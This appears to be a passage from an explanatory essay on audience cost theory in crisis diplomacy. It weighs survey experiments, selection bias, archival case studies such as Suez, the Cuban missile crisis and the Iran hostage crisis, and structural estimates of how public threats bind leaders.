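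They suggest that laws or automated systems could enforce these rules, and cite the DEFCON alert levels as an existing system of planned responses visible to adversaries. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviet Union would immediately notice any reduction in American readiness. But the confusion over the 1973 alert shows that an adversary can notice a planned signal and still misread it. A rule under which a quiet harbour signals resolve would be especially dangerous if Belmar hadn't studied Arden's law. Someone would also have to assess Arden's resolve honestly, and an irresolute government would have a strong incentive to interfere with that assessment.

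### Ordinary respondents and governments

Takei and colleagues give three reasons for surveying the public instead of officials. First, few officials take part in surveys, so a small effect would be hard to detect. Second, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo found in 2021 that their results on how Americans judge resolve largely held among members of the Knesset. Third, public opinion in the target country can influence the government.

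The second reason is good evidence that politicians and ordinary people reason alike when they read the same short description. It is weaker evidence about a real crisis, because members of parliament answering a survey don't have intelligence reports, advisers who disagree, or years of dealing with the other government. Takei and colleagues cite earlier work by Yarhi-Milo, who found that experienced leaders relied more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. Survey respondents have no existing beliefs about Country A, but a president who has thought for years that Arden is bluffing may find a way to dismiss the broadcast.

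How quickly people decide may also matter. Kertzer and two co-authors argue in *Shooting from the Hip* that intuition favours standing firm and demonstrating resolve, while careful thought favours diplomacy and cooperation. People answering an online survey probably rely on intuition. A government has more time and more people to examine its first reaction, though it may not use them in a fast-moving crisis.

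The third reason applies even if officials and the public judge threats differently. In *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020) asked Israeli legislators to consider a crisis and randomly varied what they learned about public opinion. Takei and colleagues cite this research as evidence that the public's views influence what politicians prefer. If Belmar's citizens believe Arden's threat, they may press their president to call off the landing, even if he thinks Arden is bluffing. But they could instead demand that he stand up to Arden, so a threat that the public believes doesn't necessarily make the target more likely to give way.

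## Evidence from real crises

Historical crises have real stakes, such as territory or an election, that surveys about broken threats lack. But leaders choose which threats to make and which to abandon, and those choices distort what researchers can learn from the outcomes.

### Why the visible retreats mislead

Suppose 300 leaders make public threats. Retreat would carry an audience cost of 10 for 100 of them, 50 for another 100, and 120 for the rest. Opponents know each leader's audience cost and resist fewer threats from leaders whose cost is higher. A leader whose threat is resisted must either retreat or go to war. War would leave her worse off than a quiet concession by an amount between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. She retreats if that amount is larger than her audience cost.

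| Audience cost | Threats | Threats opponents resist | Retreats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 120 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The average audience cost is 60 among all 300 leaders but only 19 among the 115 who back down. No leader incurs the cost of 120, although the prospect of it makes 100 opponents give way. A researcher who studied only the leaders who backed down would conclude that audiences hardly punish it.

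According to Snyder and Borghard, an early test by Christopher Gelpi and Joseph Grieco suggested that audience costs don't add to the punishment of democratic leaders. That result could mean audience costs are weak, or that they are strong enough to keep the most vulnerable leaders from retreating. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* notes that some researchers therefore call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science, and credits the label to Schultz's *Why we needed audience costs and what we need now* (2012).

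Snyder and Borghard think this argument goes too far. They argue that an audience cost can have no effect unless the leader risks punishment, and that leaders do sometimes abandon threats, so researchers can observe the consequences. But the table shows why the leaders who abandon threats may be unrepresentative. A penalty can also be effective when there is almost no chance that anyone will incur it. The leaders in the bottom row never have to choose between war and retreat, because their opponents can foresee which one they would choose.

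### Searching the archives

If fear of a penalty keeps a leader from retreating, records of what she and her advisers said before deciding may show it. Searching for this kind of evidence is called process tracing, and in 2001 Schultz recommended using it to study audience costs.

Snyder and Borghard examined crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state. They looked for the cases that audience cost theory should explain most easily. These were crises with a clear ultimatum, preferably backed by a show of force, or ones in which leaders privately feared punishment or historians had concluded that a leader's own rhetoric trapped him. The four main cases were Suez in 1956, the Sino-Indian war and the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and the Iran hostage crisis that began in 1979. In each, they used sources such as polls, legislative speeches and newspapers to judge whether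 the threat was clear, whether and why the public punished the leader, and whether the target understood the leader's position at home.

Marc Trachtenberg published a similar study, *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis*, in 2012. It covers twelve crises from 1875 to 1962, which are listed in the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*. Each involved great powers, at least one of which was a democracy, and ended without war. He mainly tested whether the opponent understood that a democratic leader would find it hard to give way. By leaving out crises that ended in war, he also left out any in which both sides had committed themselves too firmly to back down. His study is therefore better suited to testing whether public threats persuade opponents than whether they cause wars.

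Both studies found little sign of audience costs. Snyder and Borghard give four reasons. Leaders avoid threats clear enough to bind them. Voters care more about the policy than about whether their leaders kept their word. Voters also care about national honour whether or not their leaders made a threat. Authoritarian targets don't think about the threatening leader's domestic audience in the way the theory requires.

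### Leaders who prefer to be vague

In the 1970s Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied threats in twentieth-century crises and found no leader who had used a threat to create a new commitment. Leaders who issued clear ultimatums had almost always decided to fight already. Others warned of "grave consequences" without saying what they would do or what would trigger it.

A vague threat lets a leader claim later that a minor response fulfilled it. Snyder and Borghard also think it is sensible to be this cautious, because leaders use crises partly to find out how far the other side will go, and committing themselves before they know would lead to more unnecessary wars. Trachtenberg found similar caution in the Eastern Crisis of 1877–78, when Britain opposed Russia's terms for ending its war with the Ottoman Empire. He concluded that Prime Minister Disraeli had made no precise commitment that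 anyone could blame him for breaking.

The journal *Security Studies* published replies to Trachtenberg in a symposium, *Do audience costs exist?* (2012). One reply, *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (Slantchev, 2012), argues that the preference for vague threats supports part of the theory, because leaders who could abandon clear commitments without penalty would have no reason to avoid making them.

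This is a good reply to the view that broken threats carry no audience costs, but Snyder and Borghard claim only that those costs are small. Leaders may also be vague for other reasons. Slantchev accepts that a clear threat can provoke the target into military countermeasures or draw other states into the dispute.

Comparing leaders' public statements with their private ones would help. Suppose Arden's prime minister tells Belmar privately that her navy will fire on the landing craft, but says on television only that a landing would be "very serious". Belmar already knows about the threat, so she must be worried about how other people would react to it. They could be her own voters, Belmar's voters or her allies.

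Even if leaders are vague because they fear their own voters, Fearon's larger claim still fails, because a penalty that leaders nearly always avoid can't do much to make their threats believable.

Public statements and published records can make it harder or more politically damaging for leaders to back down. Slantchev cites the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain and France confronted each other over the upper Nile. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published diplomatic papers, apparently hoping to calm the public, but they set off such fierce speeches that he could no longer make even minor concessions. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the German foreign secretary, Kiderlen, deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling, and the German government suffered heavy political damage when it accepted what many Germans saw as a humiliating defeat.

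Neither case is clear evidence for audience costs. Snyder and Borghard note that the British public was furious about the French advance before Salisbury published anything. Slantchev agrees, in a longer draft of his reply, *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, that British military moves, rather than speeches or published papers, made France give way. German nationalists might have resented a poor settlement even if Kiderlen had kept quiet.

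### Voters who welcomed the retreat

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, which a British- and French-owned company had been running. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt, then used the invasion as a pretext for an ultimatum. They gave Israel and Egypt 12 hours to pull back ten miles from the canal, and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Otherwise, they said, they would use whatever force they needed.

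Nasser refused. British and French aircraft bombed Egyptian airfields, and a small force landed at the northern end of the canal. The United States then threatened to cut off financial help while the pound was in trouble, and Britain and France stopped their attack on 6 November. Snyder and Borghard collected British polls from before, during and after the crisis.

| Date in 1956 | Question | Favourable | Unfavourable |
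|---|---|---|---|
| September | Should Britain give Egypt an ultimatum and threaten to send troops? | 34% | 49% |
| 1–2 November | Is Britain right to take military action? | 37% | 44% |
| December | Was Britain right to take military action? | 49% | 36% |
| December | Was Britain right to accept the ceasefire? | 53% | 34% |

Just after the Suez ceasefire, 53% of British respondents agreed with how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the situation. In August, 59% had approved of his government's handling of it. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of ill health, although some hawkish Conservatives may also have encouraged him to go. His party won a larger majority at the next election. The Labour opposition mostly attacked him for using force rather than for stopping, and the Conservatives who objected to the withdrawal had wanted a hard line from the beginning. In France, satisfaction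 with Guy Mollet, the head of government, rose from 29% in July 1956 to 39% the following March.

These figures make a large, automatic penalty for a broken ultimatum implausible. They don't rule out a smaller one, because Eden might have been more popular if he had never issued the ultimatum. American pressure also gave him an excellent excuse, and survey experiments suggest that a good excuse can cancel the penalty.

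President Obama's retreat over Syria in 2013 raises some of the same problems. In August 2012 he had called the use of chemical weapons by Syria's government a "red line" that would change his "calculus". A year later a nerve gas attack killed many people near Damascus. Obama announced that he had decided on a military strike but would first ask Congress to authorise it. In polls, more Americans opposed a strike than supported one. Before either house voted, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and Obama didn't strike.

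Obama originally promised only to reconsider his policy on Syria, but many people took this as a promise to use force. So vague language doesn't always protect a leader from being accused of breaking her word. The effect on American credibility is harder to judge. Obama's critics said he had taught adversaries to ignore American threats, but Syria agreed to give up its declared chemical weapons stockpile while he was still threatening to strike. His approval ratings don't show whether he incurred an audience cost, because they combine any anger about the unfulfilled threat with relief at avoiding a war and opinions about everything else he was doing.

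### Anger that came before the threat

President Carter suffered politically for his weakness in a crisis. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and held its staff hostage. That December, 76% of Americans approved of how he was handling the hostage crisis. By June 1980, 74% rated his handling negatively, and in November he lost the presidential election.

During the Iran hostage crisis, Carter threatened military action but did little to carry out the threat. On 17 April 1980, he said that if new sanctions failed, the only next step he could see was "some sort of military action". A rescue mission a week later failed, and he took no further military action. But Snyder and Borghard show that the public had turned against him before he made the threat. In January, 58% thought he should have done more, and on 8 April, 77% said it had been a big mistake not to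 give Iran an ultimatum in the first 72 hours. Public impatience helped push Carter into making the threat.

One poll question comes close to a before-and-after test. On 8 April, 71% agreed that the United States had been at the mercy of Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, and looked "weak and helpless". In December, after the threat and the failed rescue, 70% agreed. This suggests that most of the humiliation came from the hostage-taking. The question is crude, though, because people who already agreed in April couldn't register further anger.

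Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints about a gap between Carter's threats to Iran and his actions, but pollsters never asked about one. Only 8% of voters said the hostages were the main influence on their choice, so their anger, whatever its cause, would explain only part of his defeat.

The Sino-Indian war raises a harder question about what counts as an audience cost. India and China disputed a remote mountain border. The Indian public first learned of the dispute in September 1959, when Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru published his government's correspondence with China. Richard Ned Lebow argued that Nehru was then trapped by the public anger he had aroused. Nehru sent troops into the disputed territory, and China attacked in October 1962.

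Snyder and Borghard disagree, arguing that Indians opposed concessions because they thought China was the aggressor and expected India to win, not because Nehru had given his word. Nehru was hawkish himself, and he ordered the crucial troop deployments at the end of 1960, when public interest had died down. In his longer draft, Slantchev treats the same war as an example of the mechanism. He says the opposition forced Nehru to publish the letters, the public outcry ended any chance of concessions, and China concluded that Nehru was now committed.

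Slantchev and Snyder and Borghard disagree partly about what an audience cost is. Slantchev suggests that a leader can incur one by persuading the public that an issue matters and then giving way, even if nobody cares about consistency. This fits the subtraction used to define audience costs at the start. If Nehru could have conceded quietly in 1959 but not after publishing the letters, publishing them raised the audience cost of retreating. Snyder and Borghard count only anger about the broken threat itself. China would have had reason to take public anger seriously whether it was about the concession or the broken threat.

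### Kennedy's warnings over Cuba

Kennedy took a public position several weeks before he made his televised demand in the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev complied with that demand, but the earlier position makes the crisis a less clear success for public threats than it appears.

Voters disliked President Kennedy's record on Cuba after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, and 70% wanted tougher action, short of war, against Fidel Castro's government. In the summer of 1962 a Republican senator, Kenneth Keating, publicised rumours of Soviet missiles on the island. On 4 September Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union deployed offensive missiles there. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said the administration had issued the warning because of domestic politics and had not seriously expected the Soviet Union to deploy them.

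On 16 October, after learning about the Soviet missiles in Cuba, Kennedy told his advisers, almost jokingly, that he should have said the month before that the United States didn't care. Since he had said it wouldn't accept the missiles, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. His regret is the best evidence in this case that a public threat made backing down worse, but he didn't say whether he was thinking of American voters or of Khrushchev.

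Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, called the missiles in Cuba primarily a domestic political problem. But he pointed out that the administration had promised only to act, not to invade, so it could keep its word with surveillance, a blockade and a further warning. Kennedy's September threat had left him the kind of flexibility that Snyder and Borghard describe.

In his televised speech on 22 October, Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles and announced a naval blockade as a first step. He set no deadline and didn't specify what he would do if the blockade failed. The next day he and his brother Robert agreed that he would have been impeached if he hadn't acted. Neither mentioned Kennedy's September warning, and a public so hostile to Castro might have punished inaction even if he had never issued it. Snyder and Borghard conclude that he did worry about audience costs,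 but only because voters were already hawkish. His approval rose from 60% before the crisis to 76% just after it, but these figures don't show how far it would have fallen if he had backed down.

There is little sign that Khrushchev reasoned as audience cost theory requires. Well before Kennedy's September warning, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Khrushchev that putting missiles in Cuba would "cause a political explosion" in the United States. Khrushchev went ahead without consulting any experts on the United States. He seems to have expected Kennedy to keep quiet about the missiles until after the November elections, by which time they would be ready to fire. An aide later recalled that even when Khrushchev publicly demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey, nobody had realised that publicity would make the trade harder for Kennedy.

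Trachtenberg came to a similar conclusion. He found that the more sophisticated Soviet officials understood how domestic politics limited an American president, but that the Soviet leadership ignored what these officials knew.

This evidence mostly concerns Khrushchev's decision to send the missiles, which he made before Kennedy had threatened anything. It shows that he failed to foresee the American reaction. It does much less to explain why he withdrew them after 22 October, when he had to consider the blockade and other American military preparations as well as Kennedy's speech. He could have learned during that week that Kennedy could not back down.

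Slantchev accuses Trachtenberg of treating such evidence inconsistently. Trachtenberg relies on the Russian ambassador's advice to his government in 1878 not to let British public opinion provoke it, but gives little weight to Gromyko's warning in 1962. Slantchev also sees a contradiction in Trachtenberg's claims that leaders avoid public commitments because these would bind them and that opponents are right to ignore such commitments. If a commitment would bind a leader, opponents should take it seriously.

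But both claims can be true if leaders understand their own politics better than foreigners do. Kennedy knew what Congress might do to him, while Khrushchev had to guess. Snyder and Borghard cite psychological research showing that people see an opponent as more united than it is and attribute its behaviour to character rather than domestic pressure. A leader who makes these mistakes can overlook a real audience cost that the opponent faces.

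### How much silence in the archives proves

Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, doubt that audience costs exist in the form Fearon described, but they don't think case studies can settle the question. A leader who plans to bind herself by stirring up the public has good reason not to write the plan down, because voters who learned of it might not react as she intended. She might also act on instinct, without working out why a public promise would strengthen her position. Historians who infer from missing documents that she had no such plan assume that leaders usually record their motives.

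A hypothetical example shows how much this objection matters. Suppose that when audience costs affect a crisis, the archives have a 30% chance of showing it, and that they never show an effect that wasn't there. A historian searches the records of twelve crises and finds nothing. If audience costs had affected all twelve, the chance of this result would be 0.7<sup>12</sup>, or about 1.4%. If each crisis had only a one in four chance of being affected, the chance of finding nothing would be about 39%.

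Finding no mention of audience costs in twelve archives would be strong evidence against the claim that they matter in every crisis, but weak evidence that they never matter. This favours Snyder and Borghard's conclusion that the mechanism is rare over the stronger claim that it doesn't exist. The real archives also contain some relevant discussion, since Kennedy's advisers did talk about the domestic political consequences of inaction.

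Gartzke and Lupu also object to choosing the cases where audience costs should be most visible. They argue that this choice suits a test of whether audience costs affect outcomes, when the question is how audience costs do so. They recommend testing the theory's assumptions directly, starting with whether the public knows enough about a crisis to react to it. They concede that critics can count the difficulty of testing the theory as evidence against it.

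### Inferring the cost from what states do

Researchers can also get around the selection problem with structural estimation, which infers the audience cost from states' choices rather than from what happens to leaders who back down. They build a model of a crisis in which the audience cost is an unknown number, calculate how often states would threaten, fight and back down at each possible value, and pick the value whose predictions best match the record.

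In the original one-shot game, where Arden's cost of war, *k*, ranged from 20 to 120, only 30 of 100 possible prime ministers would fight without an audience cost. Suppose all 100 make a threat, Belmar resists every time, and 60 fight. The researcher can infer an audience cost of 30 without seeing any of the 40 who back down lose an election.

The estimated audience cost depends on the model. If *k* really ranged from 0 to 100, then 50 prime ministers would fight even without an audience cost, and the same 60 fights would imply a cost of only 10. If all 100 fought, the researcher could set only a minimum for the audience cost.

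*Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (Kurizaki and Whang 2015) used this method to estimate both the audience costs that leaders incurred and those they avoided. It found audience costs under various kinds of government, but they were larger in democracies. Leaders of highly democratic states could face costs large enough to make them prefer war to a concession. The paper also found that leaders' choices reflected these costs, which supports the idea that visible retreats are a biased sample. Kurizaki and Whang's slides on the paper list Snyder and Borghard's case studies among the tests that ignore this bias.

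In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco follow 179 pairs of countries for 180 months. Each month, both countries choose peaceful, crisis-level or war-level behaviour, taking into account what they expect in later months. A country incurs an audience cost if it backs down from a dispute while its opponent keeps going.

| | Kurizaki and Whang | Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco |
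|---|---|---|
| Period | 1919–1939 | 1993–2007 |
| Model | A single crisis in which states move in turn | Repeated disputes in which both states choose every month |
| Who can incur the cost | The state that starts the crisis | Either state |
| How the cost varies | In a straight line with a country's democracy score | Estimated separately for each country |
| Effect of a larger cost on the opponent | More likely to give way | More likely to give way in 75% of cases |
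| Effect on starting disputes | Less likely to start one | More likely to start one in 81% of cases |

(The percentages count each pair of countries twice, once for a change in each country's audience cost.)

The two studies disagree about whether a larger audience cost makes a leader more cautious. A larger audience cost gives her more to lose if she starts a dispute and then backs down. But it also makes her less likely to back down and her opponent more likely to, so starting a dispute becomes more attractive. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimate that the second effect is usually larger.

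Raising one country's audience cost has the opposite effect on its opponent, which becomes less likely to start a dispute in 84% of cases. This deterrent effect is usually the stronger of the two, so a larger cost for one country increases the long-run chance of peace in 65% of cases. Raising both countries' costs increases it for 80% of pairs. Peace here means neither crisis nor war, so these figures don't show separately how audience costs affect the chance of war.

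Israel and Lebanon are an exception. A small increase in Israel's audience cost makes peace more likely, but a similar increase in Lebanon's lowers the chance of peace by about 10 percentage points. Both countries then start fewer disputes, but their disputes last longer because neither wants to be the first to stop.

In this model a country can incur an audience cost without ever having made a threat, so the estimates may include anger about the issue itself. They therefore don't show whether breaking a threat adds to that anger, which is Snyder and Borghard's question. Each country in the model also receives new private information every month, unrelated to the month before, so an opponent can't gradually learn how resolved a leader is, and the results are evidence more about commitment than about signalling.

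Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco also found that democracies with long-standing rivals, such as South Korea, Israel and India, tend to have smaller audience costs than other democracies. Their voters may be more willing to let a leader back down because they know how bad a war would be, although South Korea's dependence on American military support could also explain its result. If voters in these countries do forgive retreats more easily, public threats will be less convincing in some of the rivalries where misjudging a threat would be most dangerous.
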